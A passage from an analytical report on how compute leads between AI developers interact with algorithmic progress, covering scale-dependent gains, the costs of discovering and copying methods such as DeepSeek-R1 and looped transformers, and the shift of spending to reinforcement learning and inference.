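That is very close to the 0.28 from Gundlach and colleagues' curves, on a different task and with far more compute. Some of the agreement must be luck, since two points always fit a line and the second comparison was with several older models working together.

### Gains since the transformer

One architecture change in 2017 is not much of a basis for a forecast, and more recent methods don't all change a compute lead in the same direction.

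Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest recent case of a gain that grows. They save compute by splitting part of the network into many small sub-networks and using only a few of them for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant gain of 2. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found, in *Towards Greater Leverage*, that the gain over an ordinary "dense" model rises with compute and passes 7 at 10²² FLOP. As a check, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that puts the gain at 20 with only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both studies that examined scale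 found that the gain grows, which would make the 88% figure too low.

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, show the opposite pattern. Researchers have claimed twofold speed-ups for several new ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them against a properly tuned version of AdamW, the usual optimizer. The best speed-up was 1.4-fold in models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Training compute rises roughly 85-fold between those sizes, so a is about −0.05, which would shrink A's lead from 10 to just under 9. This helps the smaller developer, but too little to matter in a contest like this one.

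Better training data may help B more than A. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less for larger models because these have room to absorb poor text along with good. If better data were worth a factor of 8 to B but only 6 to A, the gap would fall from 10 to 7.5.

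Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found direct evidence for that suspicion in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of web text, both raw and filtered. Filtering helped when compute was low, but in their main comparison, large enough models that trained for long enough did better on the raw text than on any of five filtered versions. They predict that raw text will overtake filtered text on their full web collection, of 240 trillion tokens, only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 10,000 times A's budget, so filtering should still help both developers, though perhaps A less than B.

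Nobody has measured a comparable curve for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Forethought expects the gain to grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to have anything to reward, and small models stop improving earlier. It calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Reinforcement learning may also have its own limits.

On this evidence, a new architecture that everyone can use is more likely to widen a compute lead than to narrow it. Smaller refinements mostly leave the lead unchanged, and better data may narrow it somewhat. We can infer little from this evidence about a method that only B has, because Google researchers published the transformer and anyone could use it.

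### Why a gain needs a scale beside it

People often quote a compute-equivalent gain as if it were a fixed property of a method, like its name. The transformer shows what goes wrong. Besides their own estimate, Ho and colleagues quote a figure of 61 from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation model. With the other estimates, that gives a wide choice:

| Estimate | Where it applies | Transformer's gain |
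|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss 3.4 above the minimum | 7.9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Older system using 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss 2.5 above the minimum | 29 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Older system using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 52 |
| Hernandez and Brown | English–French translation | 61 |
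| Gundlach and colleagues | 2017 compute levels | 77 |

The same experiments produce both 7.9 and 77 as figures for the transformer's improvement, so people can make it look modest or revolutionary by choosing which one to quote. The choice of target has a similar effect on estimates of overall progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that a well-known estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, which makes newer methods look less important.

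The result also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models and assume, as they do elsewhere, that these have a constant gain of 2 over dense transformers. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all over dense transformers after the initial doubling. For A and B, the relevant comparison is with whatever they use today, so a growth rate measured from LSTMs is of very little use to them.

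Ho and colleagues' trend is often rounded to a threefold gain each year. At that rate, B would at best match A's current capabilities in about two years, since 3 × 3 is nearly 10, the size of A's compute lead. Forecasts often wrongly conclude that B will have caught up by then, but A will also have improved if it uses the same methods. B may not even get the full threefold gain, because part of the historical trend came from developers training at ever larger scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a newer statistical study that estimates progress from models' scores on many tests, didn't resolve this problem because it had too few suitable models to examine how gains depend on scale.

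A small test can make a method look harmful when it would help at full scale. The earlier method with a = 0.2 gives B a gain of 5 in its full training run, but the same formula gives a gain of 0.5 in a test 10,000 times smaller, so the new method would look worse than the old one. Sanderson and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small language models at two sizes. The techniques they had classed as dependent on compute hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one.

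The remedy is to measure the gain at two or more scales, as far apart as the budget allows, and calculate a from the results. If B announces a 20-fold gain from tests at 10²² FLOP, its full run will still use a thousand times as much compute as those tests. With a = −0.1, the gain would fall to about 11 in the full run, and B would be only just ahead of A.

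## How to estimate the cost of discovering and copying a new method

A small developer with a better method can lead a larger rival until the rival has the method too. How long that takes depends partly on the method's cost, which requires three separate estimates, though people often quote only one. The first is the cost of demonstrating that the method works, usually in a small model. The second is the cost for a rival to copy it and get roughly the same results. The third is the cost of a version that leads the field, which uses the method with as much compute as the best-equipped developers have.

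Demonstrating a new method can take far less compute than training a leading model. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its models. One H100 running at 30% of its peak could do that much computation in a day and a half. A leading model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million times as much.

### What past discoveries cost

The transformer figure comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including variants trained for comparison.

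He also recorded how much hardware each innovation used, because some need many chips but little calculation. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, took negligible FLOP, but its inventors needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s to test it. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP.

Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations researchers could have made with limited compute. They could have made about half with no more than the training compute of GPT-2, and also about half with no more than eight H100s. These estimates probably understate what small groups can do, since researchers with limited compute would run their chips for longer and plan experiments more carefully.

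The compute used to discover a new method is rising, though. Barnett found that it grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP. Chips get cheaper much more slowly than that, so most of the growth comes from researchers spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 1% of the largest training run of a developer who trains at up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10% of the largest run of a rival with a tenth of the compute.

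There are several reasons to treat these figures as lower bounds on what the discoveries really used:

- Barnett counts only experiments that reached the published paper, so failed attempts are missing.
- He leaves out later work that showed an innovation still helped in large models, and earlier work that it built on.
- Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their innovations, and theirs may need more compute.
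- The list covers only pretraining, so it includes none of the methods behind reasoning models.

The missing failures matter most to someone judging a compute lead. A developer can't choose to run only the experiments that work.

### The cost of the search

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company SSI, argues in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, that compute no longer holds discovery back. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, needed two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever compares to about two of today's. He also mentions ResNet, a 2015 design for very deep networks, and suggests more tentatively that the reasoning method behind o1 didn't need especially large amounts of compute either.

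His transformer figure is, if anything, too high. According to Barnett, the inventors trained everything on one machine with eight GPUs, whose combined peak speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

Sutskever says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to show convincingly that the ideas worked, whereas now the computers are large enough and ideas are scarce. He grants that more compute helps to build the best system, especially when everyone is working in the same paradigm. So his argument is mainly about first showing that an idea works, rather than building the leading system.

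Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design as it kept working at larger and larger scales, not on the strength of its first paper. He asked how SSI, if it has 50 ideas, will know which is the next transformer without the compute to try them at scale. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spend most of their larger sums on inference, product staff and many competing projects. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reported to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

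We can put rough numbers on the 50 ideas. Suppose each takes 10²¹ FLOP to try in a small model, and the five most promising then get a larger test of 10²³ FLOP each. The total is

50 × 10²¹ + 5 × 10²³ = 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

If one idea succeeds and its inventors publish only the small test, the published figure will be 10²¹ FLOP, although the whole search took 550 times as much. A university group with eight H100s running at 30% of peak would need about seven years for the whole search. A developer capable of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run could do it with under 6% of that compute. So Sutskever's argument is fairly convincing for a company with billions of dollars, but less so for a small laboratory, unless one of its first few ideas works.

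The opposite view is that progress in methods comes mainly from compute spent on experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build it into a model borrowed from the economics of research. With M for the quality of methods and E for the compute spent on experiments,

dM/dt ∝ M^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. When experimental compute E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of methods M settles at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves the growth rate of M.

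Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute for leading models has, λ/β is about 0.78. If neither side learned from the other, a developer that always had ten times its rival's experimental compute would end up with methods about six times as good (10^0.78). Its tenfold lead in compute would then become a sixtyfold lead in effective compute.

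However, the model assumes its main point, because Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to research in their main version, an assumption they call contestable. They tested a prediction on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods, and those trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, much as predicted. This result supports the part of the model about training, but it can't show whether compute or researchers produced the methods.

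The two views conflict less than they seem to. A single discovery may take little compute even if the search for it takes a lot, and a developer with more compute can search more. But a leader that searches more than each of 20 small rivals may still not be the one that finds the next big method. If a rival finds it first, the outcome depends on how easily the leader can copy it.

### How quickly rivals copied reasoning models

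OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of their own reasoning models in November, and Google released an experimental one in December. DeepSeek released its full model, R1, in January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February. Rivals therefore took two months to release a first preview and about four to release a strong model. This fits Nesov's view that incumbents copy quickly, although DeepSeek was not among the developers with the most compute.

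R1 matched o1 in some subjects but not others. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared it with the December 2024 version of o1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and o1 79.2%. R1 scored only 30% on a test of short factual questions, against o1's 47%, and was also behind on one of two software-engineering tests. An estimate of copying time based only on mathematics would therefore be too short for other uses.

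The adoption lag was longer than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1, because OpenAI must have been using its method before it released o1. DeepSeek had also done some of the work before September, since its researchers had already published the training algorithm they would use for R1. An estimate that counts from a product launch can therefore understate both how long the method stayed secret and how long it took to copy.

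Rivals learned from o1's launch mainly that the method worked, since OpenAI kept the model's full reasoning hidden. Sutskever expects the same of future breakthroughs. He told Patel that others won't learn how to build a new kind of system from seeing it, but they will learn that something different is possible. In the example with 50 ideas, a rival that knows which one works can run one small test and one large one, using about 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used in the original search.

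### What DeepSeek did, and what it paid

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own base model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored them for correctness and format. How far training then moved the model towards an attempt, or away from it, depended on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (score − average of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

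If four of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an attempt is going. Using the group's average instead saves the memory and computation that network would need.

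After 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made the final R1 in further stages, using selected examples of good answers and more reinforcement learning.

The formula also shows why the base model matters so much. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. A base model that succeeds 15.6% of the time on every problem has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 8% for a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time.

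DeepSeek's researchers ran into this dependence when they first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked once they moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size wasn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics reached 22% after the same kind of training, against 8% for the version trained to follow instructions. But a rival would still have needed a good base model to copy o1 this way.

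The training cost looks very different depending on whether it includes that base model. Guo and colleagues give the figures for R1, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives those for the base model. Both count hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assume a rent of $2 an hour.

| Part of the work | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
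| Base model (DeepSeek-V3-Base) | 2,783,000 | $5,566,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | $5,860,000 |

The new method accounts for $294,000, or 5% of the total. That figure applies to a developer that already has a comparable base model, as all the incumbents did. If a developer has to train one, $5.9 million is a closer estimate. DeepSeek published its base model for download, so later copiers could use the new method at the lower cost without training their own base model.

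### What the cheapest copies took for granted

Within weeks of R1's release, academic groups announced copies for the price of a meal. They had copied quite different things.

A group at Berkeley released TinyZero, which applied DeepSeek's kind of reinforcement learning to a puzzle game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to try out combinations and check its own work. TinyZero replicated the method on only one easy task and didn't produce a model that competed with o1. But it showed that other people could make the training work, which is useful for a rival to know when deciding whether to invest.

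Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made a model called s1 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to imitate the reasoning and answers that one of Google's models had produced for 1,000 questions. The resulting model was strong at competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes what Alibaba spent on the base model and what Google spent on the model that produced the reasoning.

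Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and DeepSeek's experiments show how well it works. Guo and colleagues trained several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. They also trained one base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6%, not far below R1.

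Distillation was also much cheaper. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek's researchers went through them two or three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so for this model

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2 to 3 ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is 1,600 to 2,300 hours on an H100 at 30% of peak, or $3,000 to $5,000. (The cost of producing the examples comes on top, but DeepSeek had to pay it only once for all the models.)

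Distillation can close most of a gap for a few thousand dollars, but the copier needs a stronger model whose outputs it can use. A developer with a secret method can hide the model's reasoning or keep the model unreleased. Distillation alone also doesn't take the copier past the model it copies. Guo and colleagues concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

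An independent copy can also be hard to distinguish from a distilled one. The web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they didn't add such text on purpose, but they accept that the base model may have learned from it indirectly. Part of what looks like DeepSeek's efficiency may therefore have come from work that OpenAI paid for.

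Assessing a compute lead requires distinguishing between having a method and getting the best results with it. After R1, nearly any developer could afford the method, but the leaders then put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Neither TinyZero nor s1 measures the cost of keeping up with them.

### When an estimate counts only the final run

The most common mistake is to treat the compute cost of a model's final training run as the full cost of developing it. DeepSeek warned in its V3 report that its total of $5.576 million for the finished model excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, but many people quoted the number without that warning.

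DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million GPU-hours is believable as a figure for V3's final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used V3's size and the Chinchilla rule for training data to estimate that such a model should take about 2.5 million. The final run was also efficient. Sanderson and colleagues note that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1, which had similar or worse results.

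R1's cost figure is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older chips. DeepSeek also tried and dropped two other approaches. The first used a second model to score each step of a solution, but it was hard to define a step or to tell whether it was correct. The second was a tree search like AlphaGo's, which struggled because there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go. Guo and colleagues published these failures, so anyone copying R1 later could avoid repeating them. Copying a method may therefore cost less than inventing it, even if both figures include all the spending.

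A rough correction is to divide a final run's cost by the share of research and development spending that final runs usually take. Denain and Wu estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and 22.6% for MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was between these, the $5.9 million for R1 and its base model would imply total spending of $26 million to $61 million. Because the percentages come from other companies, the range is a better guide to the likely size of the error than to DeepSeek's actual spending.

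*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes some of the missing work. It lists how long each stage took instead of giving a single headline price, although it mentions that training the 32-billion-parameter model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. For one later stage of training, the developers didn't know the best learning rate, a setting for how strongly each example changes the model. They tried four values at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours, of which the winning run accounted for only about 9,000. They also ran several experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning, because its theory is less developed. Even this account assumes that the recipe is already known.

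A model's published cost can also leave out work done for another model. DeepSeek's report lists $10,000 for the last stage of V3's training, in which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from an early model of the R1 series. That figure doesn't include the cost of making the R1-series model. R1, in turn, reused some of V3's training examples. Someone who adds up the published costs of both models could count some work twice and miss other work.

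Estimating the cost in dollars assumes that the developer can rent the chips. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. For such a developer, an estimate in chip-hours, with a date when the chips would be available, is more useful.

### Recurrent depth, from small models to GPT-6 Astra

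Reasoning models spread fast, but a method can be public for years before a leading developer uses it at scale, as seems to have happened with recurrent depth (also called looping).

A looped transformer passes each token through the same stack of layers two or more times before producing its output, whereas an ordinary transformer does so once. Raschka (2026) explains the idea for a general audience in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* and in a shorter note, which uses the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through its 22 layers twice. Raschka points out that the model needs almost twice as much compute as an ordinary 22-layer model, but no more memory for its parameters.

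Looping saves memory but not much compute. A looped model does about as much calculation as an ordinary one with 44 separate layers. A developer short of compute gains little from it, unless memory limits the size of its models.

The first demonstrations were cheap and public. Researchers described the basic idea in 2018, in a design called the Universal Transformer. In 2025, Google researchers showed that on many reasoning tasks, a model that loops a few layers several times performs nearly as well as one with the same total number of separate layers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report. Huginn, an academic model from 2025, had 3.5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with up to 32 loops and ran it with up to 64, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok,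 trained looped models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it released a few days later. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) summarises the story and OpenAI's response. Most of the public argument was about safety, since reasoning inside the loops doesn't appear as readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of calculation in its current leading models, including Astra, was at most twice as long as GPT-4's. One commentator guessed from this that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI hasn't published the design.

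The cost of a small but serious version is easier to estimate. Nanbeige's developers trained their model on 28 trillion tokens. About a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters are in the input and output layers, which aren't looped, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's longer article. At six operations per parameter per token, counting the looped layers twice, training comes to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly 770,000 H100-hours at 30% of peak throughput, or $1.5 million.

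OpenAI trained its version, Astra, on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's chief executive. Those chips are considerably faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed they could do all of Nanbeige's training in about eight hours. Thousands of organisations could pay for a small looped model, while only a few could pay for Astra. Little of that difference comes from looping, because leading models are expensive in general.

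It isn't clear how much looping contributed to Astra's results. Raschka found Astra the best model he had used, but he calls looping a tiny change to the architecture and says a larger ordinary model would have a similar effect. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes were the best compromise, and that more passes made training much more expensive for little gain. A forecaster who credits all of Astra's improvement to looping would overestimate what a rival could get by copying it.

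There is little public sign that others have copied it at scale since. The Chinese developer Zhipu has named "effective depth" as a main direction for scaling its models and has finished its first experiments, according to a broker's note summarised in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026). 中财网's *GPT-6 Astra启用Loop Transformer 算力与AI安全迎新催* (2026) traces the plan to Zhipu's interim report for 2026. Such reports normally cover the first half of the year, so Zhipu had probably started before the news about Astra. Nanbeige had also released its model in July, two months before that news.

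Three months is a short time to design, train and release a large model, and closed developers rarely disclose their architectures. Rivals may already be training looped models, or may have tried looping and found it wasn't worth the compute. Both cases would look the same in an adoption lag measured from public releases, so a long lag isn't good evidence that a method is hard to copy.

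## How to follow spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

A developer that has copied a method still has to pay to use it, and reasoning models changed what developers pay for. Before o1, nearly all the compute used to train a leading model went into pretraining. Developers now put large amounts into reinforcement learning and inference as well. This shift would make large compute holdings less valuable if the new uses needed little compute or if their results soon stopped improving with more of it. Otherwise the holdings would keep their value, because developers could use the same chips for the new work. To find out which has happened, we need to know how much compute each use takes, how much its results improve with more, and which uses compete for the same chips.

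### How reinforcement learning grew

Reinforcement learning (RL) initially used little compute relative to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, which is why copying OpenAI's o1 looked so cheap. The paper also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart on which RL took about as much compute as pretraining, but the chart had no numbers, so the comparison is rough.

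Growth like this adds little to total training compute at first, but later adds a lot. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Raising it tenfold takes total training compute from 1.01 times the pretraining figure to 1.1 times, an increase of 9%. The next tenfold step takes the total to 2, an increase of 82%, and the one after that takes it to 11, 5.5 times as much. A small developer with a good base model can afford the early steps but not the later ones. Someone who judged the shift by R1's training cost would have wrongly concluded that large holdings no longer mattered, because RL was about to reach the later steps.

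The main disclosures of late 2026 are about pretraining, but they also help to show how much of the progress came from elsewhere. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures a base model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect it, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply that includes Anthropic's own figures. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something other than pretraining.

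OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

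Then pretraining started to improve again. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to a calculation in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

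In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation than a breakthrough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research and its unused computing capacity at the same time. If that is right, OpenAI's holdings kept their value even while it couldn't use them well for pretraining, because it used them for other work and still had them when pretraining recovered.

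Limits on pretraining could shift compute toward reinforcement learning (RL). Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warned in reply that this would give developers a reason to get more out of RL. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI better than human AI researchers.

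Moving compute into RL doesn't bring the benefits immediately, though. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous thread still being updated in late 2026, suggests that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research. If the thread's explanation is right, Anthropic, which released its first reasoning model in February 2025, needed most of a year to get the full benefit of the method.

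### What a developer gets for more RL

Researchers have long had formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more pretraining compute. They had little comparable guidance for reinforcement learning until Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to measure how extra compute affects performance.

In their main experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and they recorded its pass rate, the share of correct attempts. Individual runs took from about 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and one took 100,000.

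The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Progress is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the ceiling. The formula predicts well, at least for stable methods. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed the predicted curve closely.

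Different recipes (combinations of training settings and algorithms) had different ceilings. One of the largest differences came from rounding. Some chips run the model to produce attempts, while others adjust its parameters. The two groups use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities and is very sensitive to small mismatches. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

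Many other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling, though researchers had thought they would raise it. Some methods that looked better at low compute were worse at high compute, so comparing methods at only one scale can mislead, just as it can when measuring a compute-equivalent gain.

A ceiling that depends on the recipe weakens the link between compute and results, because extra compute can't make up for a worse recipe. Suppose two developers train the same model, with R₀ = 0.25, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1 (these three values are invented). Large spends 100,000 GPU-hours without the rounding fix, so its ceiling is 0.52. Small has the fix and spends 10,000. Then

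Large: 0.25 + 0.27 / (1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.515

Small: 0.25 + 0.36 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.55.

Small is ahead with a tenth of the compute. It passes Large's ceiling after 6,000 GPU-hours, and from then on no amount of RL compute would let Large catch up without changing its recipe. If Large learns of the fix, it reaches about 0.60 and leads again, but only by five points, and ten times more compute would add less than one point.

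However, the ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, and a developer with a lot of compute can change both. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion parameters active at a time, and found that its ceiling was higher. It matched the smaller model with one-sixth of the RL compute, according to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Once RL on one base model stops producing worthwhile gains, Large can therefore put its compute into a better base model and run RL on that model instead.

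Finding the better recipe also takes compute. The whole study would occupy eight GB200s for almost six years, or 100,000 of them for four hours. Khatri and colleagues published their results, so Small could use them without running the experiments itself, but when a developer keeps its experiments secret, its rivals have to repeat them.

### Ord's case that inference does most of the work

Ord has argued that the gains credited to RL come mostly from longer answers. A reasoning model is better than its base model because it reasons better in an answer of a given length and because it can make good use of a much longer answer. The first improvement is a one-off cost, but the developer or its customers pay for the extra length every time the model answers.

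In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used public test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to separate the gains due to RL from those due to longer answers. He assumed that its base model was the previous version of Sonnet. For each test, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and looked at how far the older model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

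| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so each cost about 30 times as much. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to suggest an even split between RL and longer answers. But they treated the reasoning model's results with "thinking" turned off as the pure effect of RL, even though its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's.

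The older model couldn't have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because RL taught its successor to use the extra length. The percentage split is therefore better evidence of who pays for compute, and when, than of which kind of compute caused the gain. It also covers only one early reasoning model. Ord says that a comparison between later generations would be more important, but that outsiders lack the data for it.

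Ord also argues that RL needs a very large increase in compute for a modest gain. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference for the same improvement, so a tenfold increase in RL compute improves the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

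Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how many customers a developer has. Call its bill for training a model T and its bill for serving that model S, and suppose RL already takes as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more RL would cost 5.5T in training but leave serving at S. The same improvement from longer answers would leave training at T but raise serving to about 3.2S. The extra RL is cheaper if

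5.5T + S < T + 3.2S, or S > 2T, roughly.

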